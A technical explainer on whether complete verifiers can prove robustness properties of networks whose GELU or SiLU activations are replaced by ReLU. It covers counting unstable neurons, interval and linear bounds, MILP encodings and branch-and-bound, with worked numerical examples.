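# Can complete verifiers handle networks converted to ReLU?

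## ReLU conversion and complete verification

ReLU conversion replaces the smooth activation function in a trained neural network with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), then trains the network a little further to recover lost accuracy. An activation function is the nonlinear function each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its graph is made of two straight lines. Many recent networks instead use GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) or SiLU (sigmoid linear unit), whose graphs lie close to ReLU's but bend gradually around zero.

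A verifier is a program that looks for a mathematical proof of a claim about a network's behavior, or for an input that refutes the claim. Complete verifiers can handle networks that are entirely piecewise linear, and they always reach a definite answer if they run for long enough. The practical question for a converted network is whether they can finish in a reasonable time.

### The verification problem

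A verifier needs a property in exact form. A widely studied one is local robustness, which Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, illustrate with a road-sign classifier: a small amount of noise on an image of a stop sign should not change the label. To make this precise, fix one image x₀ that the network labels correctly, and a small number ε. The input region is the set of all images x in which no pixel value differs from that of x₀ by more than ε. The network computes a score f_j(x) for each label j and outputs the label with the highest score. If c is the correct label, the property is

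f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0, for every other label j and every x in the input region.

Testing cannot establish robustness across the region, because the region holds far more images than anyone could run through the network. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) defines verification as a search for an input that meets a given condition. For robustness, the condition is that the input lies in the region and the network labels it wrongly. An input that meets this condition is a counterexample, and a proof that none exists is a proof of robustness.

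Isac and colleagues call an algorithm sound if its answers are always correct, and complete if it terminates on every query. A verifier with both qualities ends with either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier also gives proofs that one can rely on, but it may return "unknown", and giving it more time need not help. (A complete verifier that hits its time limit leaves the user no wiser either, which is why completeness alone settles little in practice.)

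A verifier can run for hours and still return "unknown". Shriver and colleagues ran the verifier Neurify on DAVE-2, a network of 13 layers and 82,669 neurons that computes steering angles from camera images. Neurify took 20,000 seconds per property on average and returned "unknown". They then trained a version with 8 layers and 74,045 neurons to imitate the original, and verifying each property took about 5,000 seconds on average. The smaller network had only about a tenth fewer neurons, so the neuron count was a poor guide to the time saved.

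### Why ReLU leaves finitely many cases

The number that enters a neuron's activation function is its pre-activation. ReLU multiplies a positive pre-activation by 1 and a negative one by 0. Once the sign of every pre-activation in a layer is fixed, the whole layer of ReLUs therefore acts as a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros, a description that Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, use in their analysis of ReLU networks. With weight matrices W₁ to W_L, and without the constant terms, the network becomes

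f(x) = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁ x,

which is a product of fixed matrices and hence linear in x. For one pattern of signs, a verifier can find the smallest value of f_c(x) − f_j(x) by linear programming, a standard and fast kind of optimization. A network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ sign patterns. If the smallest value is positive in every pattern that occurs within the input region, the property holds.

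A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to check by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, and let the gap between the correct label's score and its rival's be

g(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 4) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

The pre-activation of the left-hand neuron runs from 1 to 7. It is never negative, so this ReLU does nothing and one can erase it. The pre-activation x₁ + x₂ runs from −2 to 2 and can take either sign, which leaves two cases:

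- Where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the gap is 2x₁ − x₂ + 4, and its minimum is 1.
- Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the gap is x₁ − 2x₂ + 4, and its minimum is again 1.

The gap is positive throughout, and two small linear problems have proved it instead of four.

The left-hand neuron in this example is stable, meaning its pre-activation keeps the same sign over the whole input region. The other neuron is unstable because its pre-activation can take either sign. In larger networks, a verifier rarely has the exact range of a pre-activation, so it uses estimated bounds and must treat a neuron as unstable whenever those bounds allow both signs. Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, while stable neurons add none. A network with a million neurons, 20 of them unstable, has at most about a million sign patterns in the region, whereas a thousand neurons that are all unstable allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The first thing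 to check is therefore the number of unstable neurons, not the parameter count. Good verifiers avoid listing every pattern, but all known methods still face exponential growth in the worst case. Isac and colleagues note that verifying piecewise-linear networks is NP-complete.

GELU and SiLU cannot be split this way. GELU is x·Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and SiLU is x·σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). ReLU multiplies x by either 0 or 1, but Φ(x) and σ(x) vary smoothly between 0 and 1, so both functions remain curved even when the sign of x is fixed. With GELU in the small network above, even the left-hand neuron, whose pre-activation is always positive, would no longer be linear.

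Verifiers can still enclose the curve between straight lines. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, note that existing techniques depend on handcrafted enclosures for each activation function. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) instead approximates each curve with straight segments and bounds the resulting error.

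The difference between smooth and piecewise-linear networks depends partly on an open question in mathematics. Isac and colleagues proved that the existence of an algorithm that always decides verification for a set of activation functions including sigmoid and tanh is equivalent to Alfred Tarski's problem about the real numbers with the exponential function, which has been open since the 1950s. In 2023 they knew of no algorithm guaranteed to terminate with a correct answer on smooth networks. *Verisig* (2018) had already shown that the sigmoid case is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. Neither result covers GELU or SiLU, so the theorems only suggest by analogy that verifying networks with those functions may be similarly hard.

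The theorems also matter less when an approximate answer is enough. Isac and colleagues point out that computing a network's output range to within a small error tolerance is NP-complete for both smooth and piecewise-linear activations, provided the function's slope is bounded, as it is for GELU and SiLU. In worst-case theory, a user who can accept that tolerance therefore gives up little by keeping the smooth network, though conversion would in principle add an exact answer.

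### How conversion works

An engineer converts a trained network by replacing each GELU or SiLU with ReLU and leaving everything else, including the weights, unchanged. The network keeps much of its behaviour because the functions agree at zero and approach one another far from it, as Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) observe for SiLU and ReLU in *Stochastic activations*. It loses some accuracy, however, because later layers learned to work with small values that ReLU alters or sets to zero. The engineer therefore resumes training with ReLU, usually on the original kind of data and at a low learning rate, then compares the converted network with the original on examples not used to train either.

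Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a property proved for the converted network may not hold for the original. Two networks with the same accuracy can still give different outputs for particular inputs. Anyone who needs the guarantee has to deploy the converted network.

In *λ-GELU*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy networks lose on five tabular and image tasks when ReLU replaces their original activations, before any fine-tuning. The accuracy of a ResNet-18, a common convolutional image classifier, fell from 95% to 92% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and from 74% to 67% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes).

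Pérez-Corral and colleagues also tried preparing networks for the swap during training. Their variant of GELU is x·Φ(λx), which equals GELU at λ = 1 and approaches ReLU as λ grows. They trained normally for the first quarter of training, raised λ steadily towards about 160 over the rest, and then swapped in ReLU, again with no training afterwards. With this preparation, the ResNet-18 kept its 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and fell only from 74% to 72% on CIFAR-100. The benefit was slight on Adult, a table of census data, where the gradual change itself left accuracy at 81%, compared with 85% for plain GELU and 80% after a swap without preparation. The method also requires control over three quarters of the training run, which someone with an already trained network does not have. The swap severely degraded the language model GPT-2 with or without preparation, and they suggest that fine-tuning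 after the swap may be necessary there.

### Accuracy after fine-tuning

Converted networks mostly lose little performance if they are fine-tuned. In an early example, *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) converted BERT-Large, a language model that uses GELU. After 400 more steps of pre-training, compared with about 10,000 for the original, its training loss was close to the old level. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) converted two language models with seven billion parameters each, Falcon (GELU) and Llama (SiLU), and fine-tuned them on 30 billion tokens, or short pieces of text. Shvetsov and colleagues fine-tuned three converted GELU image classifiers for one epoch each, or one pass through the training data.

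| Source | Network | Measure | Before | After | Piecewise linear throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT-Large | SST-2 (sentiment of a sentence) | 93.5% | 93.1% | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT-Large | MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 85.2% | 84.8% | No |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | Falcon 7B | Mean of nine language tasks | 66.8% | 65.2% | No |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | Llama 7B | Mean of nine language tasks | 68.4% | 67.1% | No |
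| Shvetsov and colleagues | Fully connected network | Image classification | 51.49% | 51.55% | Yes |
| Shvetsov and colleagues | ResNet | Image classification | 94.03% | 93.05% | Yes |
| Shvetsov and colleagues | MaxViT-Tiny (convolution and attention) | Image classification | 70.30% | 70.15% | No |

Averages can hide larger losses on single tasks. Falcon dropped from 74.5% to 69.2% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Llama probably dropped only from about 56.3% to 55.2%. Mirzadeh and colleagues list its score before conversion as 69.9%, but this is probably a misprint, because the nine scores give the stated mean of 68.4% only with the lower figure.

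The two rows marked "Yes" matter most for verification, and their results are less encouraging than the table as a whole. The fully connected network lost no accuracy but classifies barely half its images correctly, and a proof of robustness is useful only for correctly classified images. The ResNet lost about one point. Shvetsov and colleagues also trained the same architectures with ReLU from the start. The ResNet reached 93.8%, better than the converted one, while the fully connected network reached only 46.6%. When retraining a small convolutional network is feasible, training it with ReLU from scratch is worth trying before assuming that conversion is better.

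In language models, switching to ReLU late in training worked better than using ReLU throughout. Lomeli and colleagues trained models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and changed the activation to ReLU for the last 5% of training. The loss jumped at the switch and soon recovered. The best results came from models that, before the switch, had alternated at random between SiLU and ReLU on negative inputs. At 1.5 billion parameters, their final validation loss was between 2.138 and 2.148 (lower is better), compared with 2.161 for ReLU throughout and 2.122 for SiLU throughout.

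### What the conversions were for

Most of this work aimed to reduce the computation needed to run a network, not to verify it. Zhang, Mirzadeh, Lomeli and their colleagues all converted networks for this reason, because when a neuron outputs zero, hardware can skip the multiplications that would have used its output. Shvetsov and colleagues also sought sparsity, the share of neurons that output zero. But sparsity is measured on one input at a time, while a verifier needs stable neurons, which keep their sign across a whole region of inputs. A network in which 90% of neurons output zero on a typical image may have far fewer than 90% stable neurons.

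Pérez-Corral and colleagues name verification tools among their motives but leave measuring the benefit to future work. Shriver and colleagues reshaped networks for verification by dropping and shrinking layers, without changing the activation. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) comes closest to a conversion made for verification. It replaces GPT-2's GELU with LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that keeps a small slope for negative inputs. Its direct verification covers a model of about 8,000 parameters on two tasks with 128 possible inputs each, few enough to check part of the claim by running every input. Evidence on how long a verifier needs for a converted network of useful size therefore has to come mostly from networks that used ReLU from the start.

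The discussion below starts with networks that become piecewise linear from input to output after conversion to ReLU, mainly fully connected and convolutional ones. Transformers such as BERT, Falcon and Llama come later because their attention and normalization layers are not piecewise linear, whatever the activation. Llama's feed-forward layer does not become piecewise linear either, because it multiplies the activation's output by a second quantity that also depends on the input. The layer therefore stays nonlinear even when the sign of every ReLU input is fixed.

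## Counting the unstable neurons of a converted network

One round of bound propagation is enough to count the unstable neurons, without searching for a proof. It computes a lower and an upper bound on every neuron, layer by layer, from the bounds on the input. Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so the count is an early sign of whether a complete verifier has a realistic chance.

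The count is informative only after the network has been converted to ReLU. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), which presents a way to speed up verifiers, defines a neuron with any activation function as stable if the relaxation, the set of straight lines that encloses the function, is exact over the neuron's range. GELU and SiLU are curved, so practically every neuron of the original network is unstable under this definition.

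### The procedure

1. Fix the input region, for example one image and a radius ε.
2. Replace the smooth activation with ReLU. Merge any batch normalization into the weights before it, which is possible because this operation only rescales and shifts each neuron by fixed amounts once training is over.
3. Compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on every pre-activation.
4. Mark a neuron as unstable if l < 0 < u. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always on, and if u ≤ 0 it is always off.
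5. Write down the number of unstable neurons in each layer, then repeat the count for other images.

In a convolutional layer, the same weights slide across the image, but each position has its own pre-activation and counts as a separate neuron.

The number of unstable neurons depends on both the network and the input region. The earlier small network, with pre-activations 2x₁ − x₂ + 4 and x₁ + x₂, has one unstable neuron when both inputs range from −1 to 1. When they range from 0.1 to 0.9, x₁ + x₂ stays between 0.2 and 1.8, so the network has no unstable neurons, and solving a single linear problem settles any question about it.

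Enlarging the region around an image never reduces the number of truly unstable neurons in a given network, but the number can fall if the network changes too. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained small convolutional classifiers on MNIST handwritten digits and counted, on average, 278 unstable neurons per image at ε = 0.1, 198 at 0.2 and 161 at 0.3 (pixel values run from 0 to 1). The counts fell because they had trained a separate network to resist each size of perturbation. Anyone who applies a published count to a converted network therefore needs to match the training as well as the architecture and ε.

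The mean number of unstable neurons per image can also be misleading. A verifier's work can grow exponentially with this number, so a few images with many unstable neurons may take up most of the computing time. The median and highest counts are worth recording alongside the mean.

Verifiers that split the region into parts recount the unstable neurons in each part. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) points out that a neuron that is unstable over the whole region may be stable on a subset of it. The count for a part is lower and applies only to that part, so a comparison between networks should use the count before the first split.

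### An exact test for the first layer

In the first layer, a formula gives the answer without any approximation. A neuron with weights w and constant term b has the pre-activation z(x) = w·x + b. If every input coordinate may move by up to ε from its value in x₀, coordinate i can change z by at most ε|wᵢ|. All coordinates can push in the same direction at once, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The pre-activation therefore covers exactly the range

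z(x₀) − ε‖w‖₁ to z(x₀) + ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |wₙ| is the l1 norm of the weights. The range crosses zero, and the neuron is unstable, exactly when

|z(x₀)| < ε‖w‖₁.

For example, suppose a neuron has weights (1, −2) and constant term 0.5, and the input is (0.2, 0.1). The central pre-activation is 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the l1 norm of the weights is 3. The neuron becomes unstable when 3ε exceeds 0.5, or ε > 1/6. At ε = 0.1 its pre-activation ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, so it is stable. At ε = 0.2 the range is −0.1 to 1.1, which includes zero, so it is unstable.

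The l1 norm sums over all of a neuron's inputs, so neurons with many inputs have wide ranges. If the weights have an average absolute value of 0.05 and ε is 0.1, a neuron connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image has a half-width (half the distance between its bounds) of about 3.9. A convolutional neuron connected to a 4 by 4 patch has a half-width of 0.08. A converted network with a convolutional first layer can therefore have far fewer unstable neurons in that layer than a network with the same number of neurons and a fully connected first layer.

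Real input regions need small corrections. If coordinates may move by different amounts rᵢ, the half-width is the sum of rᵢ|wᵢ|, and fixed pixels contribute nothing. Pixels close to black or white cannot move by the full ε in both directions, which narrows the range and shifts its centre. If preprocessing divides pixel values by 0.25, a perturbation of 8/255 becomes 32/255 at the network's input.

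### Why deeper layers need estimates

The pre-activation of a neuron in a deeper layer is the output of a smaller ReLU network, so deciding whether it can change sign is itself a verification problem. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) uses this fact to prove that checking the stability of a ReLU neuron is NP-hard in general. Tools therefore use estimated bounds, and their count includes every unstable neuron and some stable ones.

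Interval arithmetic takes the least computation of the methods. It stores one interval per neuron and bounds each neuron in the next layer by choosing the end points that give its smallest and largest values. If the outputs of one layer have half-widths δ, the pre-activations of the next have half-widths |W|δ, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then replaces any negative end point with zero. The intervals can be too wide because the method treats neurons as independent even when they depend on the same inputs.

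Xiao and colleagues give an example with one input x between 0 and 1. Two hidden neurons compute x + 2 and −x + 2, and the next neuron adds their outputs. The hidden neurons range from 2 to 3 and from 1 to 2, so interval arithmetic places the sum between 3 and 5. The sum is always 4 because x cancels. If the last neuron had a constant term of −3.5, its pre-activation would always be 0.5, but interval arithmetic would give a range of −0.5 to 1.5 and mark the neuron as unstable.

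Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give a formula for the difference in networks without activation functions. With two layers, the exact half-widths are |W₂W₁|ε, whereas interval arithmetic gives |W₂||W₁|ε. The interval bounds can be wider because taking absolute values before multiplying the matrices prevents terms of opposite sign from cancelling. In the example, W₂W₁ is 0 and |W₂||W₁| is 2, so when x varies by up to 0.5 on either side of its midpoint, the interval method gives a half-width of 1 instead of 0.

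An improved version of interval arithmetic by Xiao and colleagues recovers part of this cancellation. A neuron that is always on equals its pre-activation, so the method replaces it with its formula in terms of the previous layer and multiplies the weights through. This takes on the order of d² matrix multiplications for a network with d layers. They compared both versions of interval arithmetic with the neuron bounds that a complete verifier computed by solving linear programs. The table gives average counts per image at ε = 0.1 for two networks, one of which they trained with a penalty on unstable neurons.

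| Network | Bounds | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Excess in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | Linear programming | 61.1 | 185.3 | 31.7 | – |
| Without penalty | Improved intervals | 61.1 | 186.0 | 43.4 | 36.8% |
| Without penalty | Plain intervals | 61.1 | 188.4 | 70.0 | 120.5% |
| With penalty | Linear programming | 21.6 | 64.7 | 14.7 | – |
| With penalty | Improved intervals | 21.6 | 64.8 | 19.0 | 29.4% |
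| With penalty | Plain intervals | 21.6 | 65.3 | 33.5 | 128.5% |

All methods give the same count for the first layer, as the exact formula implies, and their counts for the second differ by less than 2%. In the third, plain interval arithmetic more than doubles the count. The effect on the total is modest here, about 15% for the network without the penalty, because the third layer has only 100 neurons. A converted ResNet-18 has many more layers after the third, so plain intervals may give a poor estimate of how many of its neurons are really unstable.

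Xiao and colleagues label the linear-programming counts "exact", but they too are upper limits. The linear programs bound a neuron using relaxations of the unstable neurons before it, so they can also count a stable neuron as unstable. They are also slower. Preparing one image for the verifier, which includes computing these bounds, took 10 seconds on average for the MNIST network without the penalty. For a larger six-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it took 402 seconds.

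Sampling gives a lower limit on the number of unstable neurons. An engineer can run many inputs from the region through the network, including corners of the region and the results of adversarial attacks, and count the neurons whose pre-activation values take both signs. Those neurons are certainly unstable. If sampling finds 900 and the bounds allow 1,000, tighter bounds can remove at most 100. If it finds only 50, tighter bounds could remove up to 950, so they are worth trying before giving up on the network.

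### Width and depth

For a given share of unstable neurons, the count grows in proportion to the layer's width. If 7% are unstable, a layer of 1,000 neurons has 70 unstable neurons and a layer of 10,000 has 700. Adding layers also raises the count, and each new layer has a larger share of unstable neurons because the bounds widen from layer to layer.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated the widening under interval arithmetic for networks with random starting weights. From one layer to the next, the average width grows by a factor of

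(n/2) · E|W|,

where n is the number of inputs to each neuron and E|W| is the average absolute weight. The division by two reflects ReLU, which on average cuts away half of each interval. For Xavier initialization, a common way to choose starting weights, they give the factor as √n/4. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels over 16 channels has 144 inputs and a growth factor of 3, while a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs has a factor of about 45.

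If interval widths grow by a factor of 3 per layer, they grow by a factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 over ten layers. A starting half-width of 1/255 reaches about 1 after five layers and nearly 3 after six. The neurons' actual values grow much more slowly, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel in a sum, while interval arithmetic adds absolute values. Once the half-widths exceed the typical size of the values, nearly every interval contains zero, and interval arithmetic marks almost all neurons as unstable from that layer on.

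The formula describes untrained networks, so for a converted network one should measure the factor by dividing each layer's average width by the previous layer's. There is little reason to expect ordinary training to have solved the problem. Mao and colleagues proved that, in randomly initialized networks without activation functions, the ratio of exact to interval width shrinks polynomially with the number of neurons per layer and exponentially with the number of layers. In experiments on ReLU networks, they found that training methods not based on interval bounds barely improved the ratio. Fine-tuning after an activation swap normally doesn't use interval bounds.

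Some of the increase in the share of unstable neurons with depth remains under tighter bounds. In the MNIST network without the penalty, the three layers hold 3,136, 1,568 and 100 neurons if each convolution halves the sides of the 28-by-28 image. The linear-programming counts are then 2%, 12% and 32% of the neurons in each layer. The true shares are somewhat higher because Xiao and colleagues had pruned some of the ReLUs. The last layer has the highest share but contributes few unstable neurons because it is small. In a network with wide later layers, a high share would apply to many neurons.

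### Estimating the count before conversion

An engineer can estimate the number of unstable neurons before fine-tuning by swapping in ReLU and running bound propagation on the network. The swap does not change first-layer pre-activations, because no activation function comes before them, but it shifts those in later layers somewhat. The estimate is useful if fine-tuning does not shift the pre-activations much further.

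The available measurements suggest that conversion usually does not change the distribution of pre-activations much. Mirzadeh and colleagues plotted the pre-activations of Falcon and Llama before and after conversion and found little change in the shape of the distribution in either model. They conclude that one can predict the share of zero outputs before fine-tuning. In Shvetsov and colleagues' image classifiers, the share of negative pre-activations went from 58.3% to 57.7% in the ResNet, from 70.5% to 74.0% in MaxViT-Tiny and from 63.2% to 70.4% in the fully connected network.

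Even the largest of these shifts should have a limited effect on the number of unstable neurons. If the fully connected network's pre-activations were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the mean would move from about −0.34 to −0.54. The density at zero would fall by about 8%, and if the bounds are narrow, the number of unstable neurons would fall by about as much. This argument is indirect because both groups recorded values on individual inputs and did not compute bounds over regions. Fine-tuning could also change the bound widths even if the distribution stays the same. The unstable neurons therefore still need to be counted again after fine-tuning.

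Long fine-tuning is more likely to make the estimate wrong. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained language models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, the ReLU model's pre-activations were closer to zero than the SiLU model's. The pre-activations of a converted network might also move closer to zero if it trained for long enough, making more neurons unstable. Their conversions were short, with Llama's fine-tuning about 3% as long as its original training.

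What matters for the count is how many pre-activations lie near zero compared with the width of the bounds. Suppose the central pre-activations in a layer follow a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, and every neuron has a half-width of 0.1. A neuron is unstable if its centre lies between −0.1 and 0.1. With Φ again standing for the cumulative normal distribution, the share is

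Φ(0.6) − Φ(0.4) = 0.726 − 0.655 ≈ 7%.

About 70 of 1,000 neurons would be unstable, even though 69% have a negative centre. For narrow bounds, multiplying the density at zero by the full width of the interval gives a quicker estimate. Here that is 0.352 × 0.2, which also gives 7%.

Bound width soon has the largest effect on the share of unstable neurons. If the centres keep the same distribution in every layer while the half-width triples with each layer, the share rises from 7% to 21%, then to 57% and 99%. The shape of the pre-activation distribution therefore matters most in early layers and under tight bounds. Real half-widths differ from neuron to neuron, so the normal curve gives only a first guess. A proper count checks whether zero lies between each neuron's own bounds.

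A neuron that is usually off may still be unstable. For example, if its pre-activation is −0.05 on the original image and can vary by 0.1 in either direction under the permitted changes, the neuron outputs zero on that image, but some permitted change turns it on. Which neurons are on also varies from input to input. In OPT-6.7B, a language model trained with ReLU, Mirzadeh and colleagues found that about 97% of feed-forward neurons were off at any one token, but about half had been on at least once within 150 tokens.

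### Shifting the ReLU threshold

Since most pre-activations in these networks are negative, raising the threshold at which ReLU turns on might leave fewer of them close to it. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced ReLU(x) with ReLU(x − 1) in Llama. This raised the share of pre-activations that give zero from roughly 65% to about 95%, and accuracy after fine-tuning was about the same as with ordinary ReLU. A verifier needs no new features to handle the shift, because subtracting 1 from each neuron's bias has the same effect.

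In the normal example, a threshold of 1 lowers the share of unstable neurons from 7% to 2.6% when the half-width is 0.1, but only from 99% to 88% when it is 2.7, so a shift cannot make up for loose bounds. If the centres had a mean of +1, the same shift would instead raise the share from 4.8% to 8.0%, because it would move the threshold to the peak of the distribution.

When the shift turns unstable neurons into neurons that are always off, it has a second benefit. Their output is exactly zero, so they add nothing to the widths in the next layer. Shi and colleagues observed that training on interval bounds tends to make neurons permanently inactive for this reason, and they warn that too many inactive neurons limit what a network can learn.

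Shvetsov and colleagues trained networks that are piecewise linear throughout, with the threshold before each ReLU following a chosen percentile of the pre-activations. Their results give some evidence of how many pre-activations can fall below the threshold before accuracy drops. The ResNet's accuracy was 94.3% with either 45% or 69% of pre-activations below the threshold, and 91.8% with 85%. The fully connected network's accuracy fell more, from 47.0% with half of the pre-activations below the threshold to 43.3% with three quarters and 24.6% with about 89%.

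Suppose again that pre-activations are normally distributed and bounds are narrow. After conversion, the ResNet's threshold lies at the 58th percentile. Moving it to the 69th would remove roughly a tenth of the unstable neurons with little apparent loss of accuracy. Moving it to the 85th would remove about 40% but lower accuracy by two or three percentage points. These estimates rest on the assumed normal distribution, and neither Mirzadeh and colleagues nor Shvetsov and colleagues counted unstable neurons at different thresholds. Their accuracy figures also come from different settings, since Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model, while Shvetsov and colleagues trained with the shifted threshold from the start.

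Changing the threshold only changes constant terms, so an engineer converting a network can check the effect directly. They can run bound propagation on the swapped network with several thresholds, compare the counts of unstable neurons, and fine-tune only the most promising version. Testing a separate threshold for each layer is equally easy. Early layers are the natural place to start, because their bounds are still narrow and later layers no longer multiply any width removed there.

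## What each unstable neuron costs a verifier

The extra work an unstable neuron causes depends on the kind of verifier. In mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), where some variables of a linear problem must be whole numbers, the verifier adds a variable for the neuron, which must be 0 or 1. In branch-and-bound, the verifier may have to split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off.

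### The exact encoding of one neuron

Call the neuron's pre-activation z and its output y, and suppose that z lies between the bounds l < 0 and u > 0. The standard MILP encoding adds a variable a and requires

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 turns the last constraint into y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this gives y = z, and z cannot be negative because y ≥ 0. Setting a = 0 turns the third constraint into y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and z ≤ 0. The two settings give exactly the two linear pieces of ReLU.

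A stable neuron needs no binary variable, because the solver can write y = z if l ≥ 0 and y = 0 if u ≤ 0. The MILP in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) therefore has one binary variable per unstable neuron. Minimizing the correct label's score minus a rival's either proves that the rival cannot win on the inputs being checked or finds a counterexample.

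Allowing a to take any value from 0 to 1 turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. As a grows, the limit u·a rises and the limit z − l(1 − a) falls. The output y can be largest where they meet, at a = (z − l)/(u − l), which leaves

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These constraints form a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so researchers call this the triangle relaxation, or the Planet relaxation after an early verifier. The triangle contains the whole graph of ReLU between l and u, so minimizing over triangles never gives a value above the true minimum. The error is largest at z = 0, where ReLU outputs 0 but the triangle allows values up to −lu/(u − l). This maximum error is 0.5 for a neuron that ranges from −1 to 1, but only about 0.05 for one that ranges from −0.05 to 1.95.

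### A proof with one split

Let x range from −1 to 1, and let the gap between the two scores be

f(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The gap is 0.2 for negative x, rises to 0.7 at x = 0.5 and stays there, so its true minimum is 0.2 and the property holds. Both neurons are unstable, since their pre-activations range from −1 to 1 and from −1.5 to 0.5.

The triangle relaxation cannot prove the property. It requires the first neuron's output to be at least 0 and at least x, and it allows the second neuron's output to reach 0.25(x + 1). The lower bound is therefore the minimum of

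0.2 + max(0, x) − 0.25(x + 1),

which is −0.05, at x = 0. At that point the relaxation combines an output of 0 from the first neuron with 0.25 from the second, which no input to the network produces. The negative bound is therefore neither a proof nor a counterexample.

Splitting on the second neuron gives two cases:

- If it is off, then x ≤ 0.5 and f = 0.2 + ReLU(x), which is at least 0.2.
- If it is on, then x ≥ 0.5 and f = 0.7 + ReLU(x) − x. ReLU(x) is never below x, so f is at least 0.7.

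Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete after two cases. The first neuron is still unstable in the first case, but the verifier never needs to split on it.

### The worst case and the usual case

With k unstable neurons, a verifier that splits on all of them ends with 2ᵏ cases. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, proves that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. One can easily check a proposed counterexample by running the network, but finding one can be as hard as finding values that make a complicated logical formula true. The theorem applies to the worst case and gives no estimate of how hard a particular network is to verify. *Reluplex* also reports that its solver often did not need to split on a ReLU at all.

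Verification usually takes less computation than this, partly because many sign patterns never occur. In the example, the second neuron cannot be on while the first is off, which leaves three patterns out of four. More generally, if d inputs vary, k neurons in the first layer divide the input region into at most C(k,0) + C(k,1) + … + C(k,d) parts, where C(k,i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons from k. With two inputs and 20 neurons, the limit is 211 parts, compared with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns. The formula rules out no patterns for images in which more pixels vary than there are unstable neurons.

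Bounds save more work, because a positive bound settles every pattern inside a case at once. Suppose a network contains 20 copies of the pair of neurons above, each with its own input, and f is 0.2 plus the sum of the 20 differences. Its 40 unstable neurons allow 2⁴⁰ patterns, or about 1.1 trillion, of which 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, actually occur. Each pair lowers the relaxation's bound by 0.25, so the bound starts at 0.2 − 5 = −4.8. Splitting on the second neuron of a pair raises the bound by 0.25 in the "off" case and by 0.75 in the "on" case. A branch with only "on" cases finishes after seven splits, while a branch with only "off" cases needs all 20. In total, the branches end in 2,745 cases.

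The growth is still exponential. With 40 pairs instead of 20, the same method needs about 5.7 million cases.

### Branch-and-bound on a GPU

Modern verifiers repeat this kind of proof on many cases in parallel. α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition VNN-COMP in 2024 and 2025, first runs an adversarial attack to look for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property without splitting. If both fail, it keeps a list of open cases, splits a batch of them, computes a lower bound for each new case and discards those with positive bounds. It repeats this until no cases remain, it finds a counterexample or time runs out.

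**Linear bounds with adjustable slopes.** Solving a linear program for every neuron takes too long on large networks. α,β-CROWN instead encloses each unstable ReLU between one line above and one below, and substitutes these lines backwards from the output until only the inputs remain. This consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. The upper line is the top of the triangle. The lower line is y ≥ αz, where any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid. In the example this gives

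f ≥ −0.05 + (α − 0.25)x.

Over x from −1 to 1, the lower bound is −0.80 for α = 1, −0.30 for α = 0 and −0.05 for α = 0.25. The best slope gives the same bound as the triangle relaxation without a linear-programming solver. The verifier searches for good slopes with gradient steps and can stop at any time, because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound.

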